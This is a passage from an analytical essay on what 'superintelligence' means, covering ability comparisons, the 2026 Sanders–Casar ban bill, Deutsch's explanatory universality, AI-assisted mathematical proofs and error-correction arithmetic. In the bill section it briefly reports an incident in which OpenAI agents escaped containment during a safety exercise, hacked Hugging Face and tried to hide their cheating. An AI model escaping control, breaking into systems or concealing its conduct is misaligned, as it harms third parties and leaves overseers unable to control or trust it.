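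Hassabis and LeCun disagree largely because they assume different resources. Hassabis was describing what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun what it can do with the time and memory it has, so their claims could both be true. Comparative definitions of superintelligence concern performance with limited resources, as the ten-year limit in the DeepMind threshold shows. A machine could therefore be far better than people by these definitions even if Hassabis is right that people could in theory learn anything computable.

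### Better on every ability

One reply to Kelly is that one mind can be better than another at every ability, and we can say so without measuring those abilities on a common scale. The table gives invented results for a person and two machines on three tests.

| | Theorems proved, out of 100 | Illnesses diagnosed correctly, out of 100 | Words of a new language learned in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
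| Person | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Machine A | 90 | 95 | 200 |
| Machine B | 99 | 60 | 500 |

Machine A beats the person on all three tests, so any overall score that rises with each ability will put it ahead. The two researchers would agree on this, even though they weight the abilities differently. "More intelligent than a person" therefore has a clear meaning in this case, however many dimensions intelligence has.

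Machine B is harder to rank because it beats the person at theorems and vocabulary but is worse at diagnosis. Whether it ranks above the person, or above machine A, depends on how much weight each ability gets. Kelly is right that minds do not all fall into a single order, but that does not rule out one mind being above another. The idea of a mind that is better than people at every ability is coherent.

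However, few definitions require superiority at every ability. Bostrom's "virtually all", like the "nearly all" in others, would include a system that surpasses everyone at everything except judging perfume. But checking whether a machine surpasses people at nearly all tasks requires counting the tasks, and the count depends on how we divide them up.

Machine B wins on two tests out of three. If a doctor divides diagnosis into twenty specialities and machine B is worse than the person in each, it wins on only 2 tests out of 22, or 9 per cent. If a mathematician divides theorem-proving into fifty branches and machine B is better in each, it wins on 51 out of 52, or 98 per cent. Dividing a subject more finely gives it more weight, even though the machine's abilities haven't changed, so "nearly all" brings back the weighting that comparing each ability separately was supposed to avoid. Weighting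 tasks by how many people do them, or by what employers pay for them, would give different results.

The way tasks are divided up affects the verdict only in borderline cases. A machine whose only weaknesses were perfume and a few other oddities would get the same verdict under every sensible division, but the verdict on a machine that was worse than people at medicine would depend on how the tasks were divided. "Nearly all" is therefore vague but coherent, with clear cases on both sides.

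"Far exceeds" needs a separate margin for each ability, because some scores have a maximum, as the Legg–Hutter score does. Machine A learns more than six times as many words as the person, but even if it diagnosed every illness, it would diagnose fewer than twice as many as the person does.

Researchers can at least describe uneven abilities more precisely. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) separate a system's *capability* (how much it can do as tasks get harder) from its *generality* (how evenly it succeeds across tasks of similar difficulty). Suppose there are 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One system solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. Another solves five tasks at every level, all mathematical. Both solve 50 tasks, so they have the same capability, but the first is far more general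 because the second fails half of the easiest tasks while solving some of the hardest.

A machine with high capability and low generality closely resembles Chilson and Schwitzgebel's strange intelligence. A superintelligence would need a great deal of both capability and generality, but the two measures still depend on the choice of tasks. Without the fifty non-mathematical tasks in the example, the second system would solve every remaining task and count as perfectly general. Using these measures also requires deciding when a task in law is as hard as a task in geometry.

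### Learning and competence

Another complaint, made by the engineer Eric Drexler in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), is that the usual definitions confuse the ability to learn with competence, the ability to do a task well now. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, although she can't yet do very much, and a surgeon intelligent because of what he can already do. The two abilities usually go together in people, but AI developers can separate them. After developers train a model and freeze it, the frozen copy can work for years without any lasting change to its skills. The training method does the learning, but before training begins it has produced nothing that can do the work.

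A machine could therefore be far more competent than people but slower to learn, or the reverse. A program that needs a million practice games to master something a child picks up in ten may still end up as the better player. A machine that learned every subject twice as fast as people would still perform poorly on its first day. Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass" people at intellectual activities is about competence. Drexler thought that a large collection of specialised AI services, including services that develop new ones, could provide superhuman competence at many tasks without any single agent having all of it.

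Goldfeder and colleagues base their definition entirely on learning. They propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, or SAI, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They argue that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the well-known definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. For example, they say that definitions based on human abilities are not really general, and that no finite system could meet definitions that cover every computable task.

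Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited energy has almost none for each task if it spreads it over infinitely many. That counts against a machine that is good at everything computable. It has much less force against Bostrom's definition, because the tasks people care about are finite in number and have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, since a specialist will do better at each. This may well be true, but a superintelligence only has to do better than people. It could be worse than AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, and still predict protein structures better than any human.

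SAI has the weighting problem too. If one system learns chess in an hour and organic chemistry in a year, and another does the reverse, which is more adaptable depends on how much weight each subject gets. Tasks outside the human range count only if they are useful, but Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined usefulness. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria and leave the choice to others.

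Drexler's distinction matters less as tasks get longer. A program that has stopped learning can play superb chess, but experts who work on a scientific problem for ten years spend much of that time finding out things that none of them knew at the start. A machine that has to do better within a year must find out at least as much. The DeepMind threshold depends only on results, but it is hard to see how a system could meet it on research problems without learning.

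### Can a lab or a law aim at superintelligence?

A research team can work towards more capable systems without deciding where superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues say they need only a rough description of ASI and a large gap between it and AGI. A court needs a more precise definition, because it has to decide whether a particular system broke the law.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is Bostrom's definition in slightly different words. A draft bill on data centres from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement's central demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably,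 and "strong public buy-in". People can sign the Statement without agreeing on which borderline systems would count as superintelligence.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed an earlier demand with a bill. They gave one definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary that accompanied the announcement, and another in their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

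| Text | How much better than people | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, early September 2026 | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sponsors' press release, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds human performance | Most domains |

Aspen Digital's handbook for lawmakers, *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), warns that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach, as these definitions show. A system that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks would be an AGI, or something less, in Genewein and colleagues' terms, but it would have counted as a superintelligence under the early summary. That summary also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The later wording is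 stricter, but it still omits "significantly", so a slight advantage in just over half of all domains might be enough. Neither version specifies whether "human" means the median person or the best one. To apply "most domains", a court would also have to count domains, which raises the same problems as machine B.

Both versions have a second test that avoids this kind of comparison. A system also counts as superintelligence if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it covers different machines. It might include a system that could design and release a plague but do nothing else well, and exclude one that was brilliant at mathematics. The test would also be hard to carry out safely.

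The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill defines these as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

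Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also says "automate", with no qualifier. The trait of deceiving humans has a similar problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide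 their cheating.

The bill's supporters have a partial answer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. In the press release, he said it would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. On that view, the bill is meant to cover some existing systems, which is a reasonable reply to the charge that its sponsors overreached by accident. But it also means that much of the bill is aimed at something other than superintelligence, since a machine can help design a weapon or deceive its users while falling far short of people in most domains.

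Others object to the remedy. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far, although he is open to a temporary pause and told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Some employees of the leading labs support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His argument does not require an exact threshold for superintelligence, but prosecutors would need one to enforce the bill's central ban.

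Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds better AI. That bill might not need to define superintelligence, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that Reason says the present bill uses once and never defines. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes it as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Limiting the law to cases without human input would make it much narrower than "greatly accelerate" does, and a company could perhaps comply by having an engineer approve each step.

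Lawmakers can also base a limit on something they can measure. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's temporary pause applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can calculate that number before training starts, without comparing the system with people. But the number measures the computing used in training rather than the system's ability. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for four years, developers could achieve with 10²⁵ operations what now takes about 81 times as many, and a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable systems.

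The meaning of "superintelligence" may soon change. Common Dreams reports that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A statute can define its own terms, so this would not change what the bill bans. But if officials follow the instruction, federal documents will describe ordinary chatbots with almost the same word that the bill uses for a machine that could overthrow the government.

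## Can people already understand anything that can be understood?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues for *explanatory universality*, the claim that people can in principle create and understand any explanation. If he is right, a superintelligence might think much faster than people and outperform thirty thousand experts, but it could never have an idea that people couldn't work out for themselves, given enough time.

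### Deutsch's argument, step by step

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, reproduces the passage. Deutsch's argument, including steps he makes elsewhere, is roughly as follows.

1. Brains are computationally universal. With enough time and paper, a person can run any program that any other mind could run.
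2. People can write down any explanation in symbols of some kind, so a universal computer can store it and work on it.
3. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and this process has no fixed boundary.
4. If people lack the speed or memory to follow an explanation, they can make up for it with tools.
5. A barrier that no extra speed or memory could remove would make part of the world inexplicable, and nobody has good reason to believe in such a barrier.
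6. Therefore other minds can differ from human minds in speed and memory, but not in what they are able to understand.

The claim about guessing and criticism is the most distinctive. Deutsch thinks systems often become universal in a single jump. The website Fourmilab gives the everyday examples of a phonetic alphabet, which can spell words that nobody has spoken yet, and ordinary numerals, which can express any whole number without new symbols. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump. In the interview *David Deutsch* (2023), he told the investor Naval that evolution could give a beetle the power to squirt boiling water at its enemies, because warm water is already a little better than cold. But it never gave any animal the power to make a campfire, because half a campfire is no use. A person can imagine the finished fire and put up with the useless stages on the way.

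Deutsch (2019) also argues that early humans needed this ability even to copy each other. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather kindling has to guess what each action is for. That would help explain how people who had no use for physics came to have brains that can learn it.

He holds parts of this view tentatively. He calls it a "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He also accepts that there could be several levels of universality, but assumes there is only one because he knows of no plausible argument for more. That is a sensible working assumption, but it doesn't rule out further levels.

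A related argument has circulated on internet forums since 2025. When AI researchers explain why they expect superintelligence, they mostly mention faster signals, bigger memories and the ability to copy what one system has learned into another. None of these is a new way of thinking, so on this view "superintelligence" is a misleading name for ordinary intelligence with superb equipment. One writer lists eight ways in which any system can respond to missing information, scarce resources or conflicting demands, and claims there are no others, so a better mind could only use these eight faster and more accurately.

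Bostrom could accept most of this. His speed superintelligence is a human mind on better hardware, so the equipment argument counts only against his quality superintelligence, which is smarter in some way other than speed. The argument is weak even there, because the main defence of the list is that nobody can say what a ninth way would be, and that would also be true if a ninth way existed and people couldn't grasp it.

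### Running a program and understanding it

Brains seem to be computationally universal if the paper people write on counts as part of the system. One critic in the online discussion objects that human memory is finite, and that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so people may be stuck with built-in categories such as an innate grammar. A defender replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it, which is a good answer to the point about storage. Built-in categories don't matter much for universality either, because a person can follow a program's rules one at a time without knowing what the symbols mean. For the same reason, people's ability to run any program is little evidence of what they can understand.

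Suppose a teacher gives a small child two rows of cards, 011 and 101, and tells her to start at the right and count the ones in each column. She writes 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, and if there are two or more, she puts an extra 1 at the top of the next column. She will write 1000. She has added 3 and 5 in binary, but she may not know that the cards stand for numbers.

Another participant in the discussion makes this objection using his childhood as an example. In kindergarten he could have learned the rules of Boolean logic, which combine ones and zeros, so he could have performed any step of a computation. But nobody could have explained to him what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for semiconductors. He would have followed the steps without knowing why. If he had forgotten one, he could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was missing.

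Deutsch would agree that running a program is not the same as understanding it. He treats computing power and the ability to explain as separate, so he needs explanatory universality as a further claim. The well-established theory of Turing machines therefore gives little support to his conclusion, which depends almost entirely on whether human guessing and criticism really have no limit.

History gives him some support. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) notes that there is little evidence of genetic change in human brains since the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, tens of thousands of years ago. With much the same brains, people have since taken up farming, developed medicine and sent robots to Mars. But this record contains only ideas that people managed to have, so it would look the same if there were others they could not have.

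The kindergarten example doesn't clearly support either side. The boy grew up and learned the physics, but his brain also grew in the meantime, so we can't tell from the example how much of the change came from learning and how much from having a better brain.

### Possible in principle and possible in a lifetime

Even if people could eventually follow any explanation, doing so may take longer than a lifetime. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations in a second. A person who did one operation every second without stopping would need about 32 million years to repeat that work by hand. At a more realistic thirty seconds per operation, for eight hours a day, it would take nearly three billion years.

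Deutsch does not expect anyone to do this. He says people can use computers to understand what they couldn't follow unaided, and quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." His critics reply that Einstein's pencil helped because he could read what he had written and reason from it in his head. If a computer does 10¹⁵ steps and prints "yes", the person has the answer but may not understand why it is right. Tools help people understand only if someone can reduce the steps to an account short enough to think about.

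Notes also don't obviously increase the number of things a person can consider at once. The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested this in 2005 with graphs in which several factors jointly affected a result. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by an amount that depends on the flavour, and the effect of the flavour might depend on the icing. Participants didn't have to remember the data, because it was all on the graph. They were still slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

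People usually get around this limit by treating a group of things as one thing. A strong chess player sees a few familiar formations where a beginner sees thirty separate pieces. Mathematicians do the same when they prove a result, name it, and then use it without thinking about its proof. If people can divide every explanation into nested pieces of three or four parts, the limit only slows them down, but nobody has shown that they can.

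The four-colour theorem may be an exception. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. The mathematician Terence Tao said there is still no conceptually clear proof, in interviews summarised by HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. Perhaps nobody has found the right idea yet, or perhaps the theorem is true only because all those cases happen to work out. In the second case, people already know everything there is to understand about the theorem, so a superintelligence could not understand it any better.

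### Minds that are closed to some ideas

Deutsch concedes there could be a "brick wall somewhere" in the universe of ideas. In the second part of Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he objects only to using that possibility as an argument. He compares people who predict such a wall to people who predict the world will end on a certain Tuesday but can't explain why it won't end on Wednesday. Someone who claims there is a limit should explain why it falls where it does.

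The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that people will never understand what it is. In his terms, the human mind is *cognitively closed* to this property, meaning that its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand the property, however hard it tried. People learn about their experiences by introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and about neurons through the senses, which reveal no experiences. McGinn thought neither source could yield a concept of what connects the two. Another kind of mind might understand the connection easily.

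The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general reason to expect limits in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that every mind has a particular structure, and that a structure that suits a mind to some thoughts is likely to put others out of its reach. People accept this about every other animal, and it would be surprising if humans were the only exception. Deutsch answers that humans are an exception, because they alone have made the jump to universality. Fodor's argument is about what to expect of minds in general, so it can't refute Deutsch, but it does mean that he needs positive evidence for the jump.

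McGinn's critics doubt that he found a real limit on human understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that monkeys can't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question of how brains produce consciousness well enough to argue about it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick added that people extend their minds with instruments, mathematics and each other's work, so the limits of an unaided brain need not be the limits of science. A long failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that people can't solve it. The ancient Greeks could ask what makes the stars shine, but it took more than two thousand years of other discoveries before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion.

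In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, points out that all human mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols. He asks whether reality suits that form or whether people use it only because they are creatures that talk. If some truths do not fit into finite strings, people cannot write down every explanation, and Deutsch's second premise is false. But a digital computer also operates only on finite strings, so the same limit would apply to a superintelligence running on one, although it could handle much longer strings than people can.

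Shanahan tries to describe a mind with a different conceptual structure. He sets aside any superiority that could come from making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He thinks human minds cannot escape a sharp division between an inner self and an outer world, because brains evolved to protect one individual. This division draws philosophers into arguments about consciousness that they can't settle but can't stop having. Shanahan imagines a society of AIs that regularly split and merge, passing their memories on. They could do science and worry about whether their senses were deceiving them. But they might conclude only that there is thought, whereas Descartes concluded "I think, therefore I am". They would not care whether a person survives being copied, because they would have no fixed idea of a person.

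Shanahan attributes the trouble to an ingrained habit of thought, whereas McGinn attributes it to a missing concept. Shanahan's AIs would differ from people in more than speed and memory, so they are a possible counterexample to the equipment argument. But they are a poor example of superintelligence, because he allows that an AI no more intelligent than a person could think in this way, and perhaps a few people could after decades of mental training. Thinking this way would not make a mind better at medicine or engineering. Shanahan was also able to explain the idea in an academic article, which suggests that people can understand it.

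Cognitive closure is hard to look for directly. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book observes that if people can't think of something, the most they can do is notice that they are confused. Machine discoveries offer a better test, because they present people with ideas no person thought of first.

### What people have made of machine discoveries

A team led by Lisa Schut tried this with AlphaZero, the Google program that taught itself chess. They searched the program's internal states for concepts that did not appear in human games, then asked four top grandmasters to find the best moves in positions that involved these concepts. After the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, all four did better on new ones.

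This is evidence that people can learn from a machine that plays far better than they do. But the study had four players and compared their performance before and after the teaching, so practice might account for some of the gain. The researchers also kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so they probably discarded any concept too strange to teach before a grandmaster saw it.

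Mathematics provided a harder test in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials, which are built from addition and multiplication. It says that if such a map never squashes two nearby points together, a condition made precise by a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, then it never sends two distant points to the same place either. On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that meets the condition but does send distant points to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

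Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check the counterexample. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place. At first it was unclear why the counterexample works, because more than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel, which imposes far more conditions than there are coefficients to adjust. The next day Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

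Tao's explanation starts from school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can come from three different pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. But if someone changes the linear and quadratic factors very slightly, they can still tell from the new cubic which factor was the linear one, as long as the two share no root. Multiplication can therefore be reversed for small changes but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

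This multiplication map involves too many variables, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. The counterexample works only if the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and for a certain choice of slice it is. Tao proves this with a page or so of calculation, but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain less in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They account for which products of variables appear in the formula, but not for the numbers in front of them. So within a day or two, people could follow every step of the example and understood most of it.

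The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to absorb. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from a known estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that he released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, and that four separate machine checks had finished without an error by the next day. Alpöge did not understand all of the proof himself, and wrote in the announcement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (reprinted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

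This counts against the claim, made by some supporters of the equipment argument, that a result nobody could explain to people would be noise and not intelligence. The proof was correct on 21 November, when no person could explain it. People may eventually understand all of it, but its correctness does not depend on that.

In an interview recorded before the announcement, which HeadTopics summarises, the mathematician Daniel Litt gave two reasons why people might fail to understand a machine's proof. Someone may have explained it badly, or it may be too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. A good deal of the difficulty with this proof comes from bad explanation. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to read the original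 and less than four weeks to read the shorter version.

Reading the lines of a proof is the easy part of understanding it. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. If the hypothesis were false, certain sums over the primes would sometimes have to grow faster than a certain rate. The hard part is building sums that provably stay below that rate. Alpöge and Claude built them with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, so primes up to a million require about a thousand.

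By early December mathematicians had understood much of the argument but not all of it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. A group in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević went further. He says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the first accounts covered only the top 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. His group set several dozen AI agents to work on the rest for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep the agents on track. The mathematicians also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, that the code used in key steps without credit.

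Slijepčević thinks people now understand the key elements well, and that a professional mathematician could check the whole proof by hand, though it would probably take several years. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that no human yet fully understands it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two expositions of more than a thousand pages each, but AI wrote much of them and nobody has reviewed them in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, expects full human understanding to be hard to reach, according to a Greek translation of its 4 December statement, *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*.

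None of this looks like cognitive closure. Nobody has reported a step whose idea they found impossible to grasp, and each week people have understood more than the week before, though two weeks is too short to tell whether that will continue. The explanations came largely from machines, and people have so far checked only part of them. Deutsch would say that tools are supposed to help in this way, and this fits his argument. It also means that people's ability to keep up with machine discoveries may depend on how well machines explain them.

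### When a difference of degree is enough

Deutsch did not expect AI of this kind to produce new ideas. In 2023 he told Naval that AI was improving in the opposite direction from AGI, because a general intelligence must consider possibilities that nobody has foreseen. The chain of √X theta lifts looks very much like such a possibility. Alpöge chose the general approach, but Claude suggested the chain's length, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. If a machine can create explanations, then by Deutsch's reasoning people and the machine can understand the same things, and they differ only in speed and memory.

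Two minds could both be capable of understanding everything, yet one might need a century to understand what the other could understand in an afternoon. Number systems can differ in a similar way. Tally marks and decimal numerals can both represent every whole number, so in one sense neither is more powerful. But writing a million takes seven decimal digits or a million tally marks, which makes tally marks unusable for running a bank.

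Definitions that compare a superintelligence with people include only what people can do in a limited time, such as the ten years Genewein and colleagues give their experts. A machine that thought exactly as people do, but a million times faster, could beat those experts on any task where thinking was the main obstacle.

Suppose that mathematicians need ten person-years to absorb a discovery as deep as the Riemann proof, and that a machine makes one such discovery a day. Keeping up would take 3,650 mathematicians working full time, with no time left for discoveries of their own. Keeping up with ten such machines would take 36,500, though better explanations from the machines would lower these numbers. So even if people could understand any given result, as Deutsch believes, the share of known results that anyone understood could keep falling.

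Explanatory universality is therefore compatible with superintelligence as most people define it, a mind that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. If it is true, it rules out a mind whose ideas people could never grasp, but nobody has yet shown that such a mind is possible.

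## How far can error correction carry a reasoner?

Deutsch's claim that people can in principle understand anything depends on their being able to keep guessing and criticising their guesses indefinitely. But everyone who reasons makes mistakes, and one early mistake in a long argument can invalidate everything that follows. Even a fast mind will not get far unless it is good at error correction, which is any process that finds and removes mistakes, such as repeating a calculation, criticising a theory or running an experiment.

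### Knowledge without certainty

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no amount of evidence can prove a general theory true. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans may still see a black one, which would refute the theory that all swans are white. Popper concluded that people guess at theories rather than derive them from observations. They then look for mistakes in their guesses and tentatively keep the ones that survive.

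Deutsch applies this even to mathematics. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler in 2021, he pointed out that beads on a table can show that three times seven equals seven times three, but nobody can do this for every pair of numbers. People know the order never matters because they have a proof, but that proof relies on rules of inference that are themselves conjectures. "We never know anything for certain," he said, though he thinks people still know a great deal. Philosophers call this view *fallibilism*. If it is right, a superintelligence would be fallible too.

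Deutsch takes fallibilism, the view that no theory ever becomes certain, to mean that people never have to stop improving their theories. He gave Naval an example from astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, but Galileo rejected this because nobody could explain why the orbits weren't circles. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses but required gravity to act instantly across any distance, a problem that Einstein's theory later removed.

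This history gives no sign of a fixed boundary, although it can't rule one out. It also makes criticism look easier than it is. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong without showing what. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they spent decades looking for another unseen planet, but the error was in Newton's theory and there was no such planet. Criticism can also lead people to reject true ideas. Deutsch mentions the doctors who rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's advice on hygiene, partly because changing their habits would have been undignified. Guessing and criticism lead to progress only if the criticisms are right often enough.

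In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also argues that only digital systems can become universal, because they can correct errors by resetting a slightly wrong signal to the nearest permitted value. In an analogue system, small errors build up. This explains why long computations need error correction, but error correction alone doesn't make a system universal. A CD player corrects errors caused by scratches, but it can only play discs. Turing's abstract machine is universal without error correction, because it is defined to run without errors.

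Criticism removes bad explanations, but it can't supply one that a mind has no way of forming. Someone who believes in cognitive closure can therefore accept everything Popper said about criticism.

### What voting can repair

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a reasoner gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

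Now suppose the reasoner makes three independent attempts at each step and goes with the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Tripling the work therefore raises the chance of completing all 1,000 steps from almost zero to about 74 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the attempts go wrong independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the errors are shared, so that at one step in 1,000, on average, every attempt makes the same mistake. Voting cannot correct these shared errors. Even if it removed all the others, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right would be at most 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

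| Attempts at each step | Success if all errors are independent | Success if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Never above 37% |

If the attempts share errors, increasing their number from five to five million would gain almost nothing. A different kind of check that caught half of the shared errors would raise the ceiling to about 61 per cent.

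The mathematician John von Neumann studied a harder version of this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), where the parts that count the votes can also fail. If each vote-counter takes three independent inputs and fails 1 per cent of the time, the error rate can never fall below 1 per cent, but it settles at about 1.03 per cent however long the computation runs. Von Neumann then sent each signal along a large bundle of wires and read the bundle as a whole, which made the chance of a wrong final answer as small as he liked.

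Error correction by majority vote works only if the parts are reliable enough. When each vote takes the majority of three inputs, each vote-counter has to fail less than one time in six. Since the vote-counters can sometimes fail, a fallible reasoner doesn't need an infallible checker, which gives Popper's view some support. However, von Neumann also assumed that the parts fail independently.

### Do errors compound in language models?

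LeCun has used similar arithmetic to argue that language models have no future as reasoners. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct.

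The mathematics is right, but critics reply that a wrong token need not make the final answer wrong. A model that has written a false line of algebra can notice the mistake, say so, and try again. People also write one word after another, and they sometimes finish long proofs. The chance of success depends on how often mistakes go uncorrected. If a reasoner makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps but corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, it will finish 1,000 steps with no uncorrected mistake about 90 per cent of the time.

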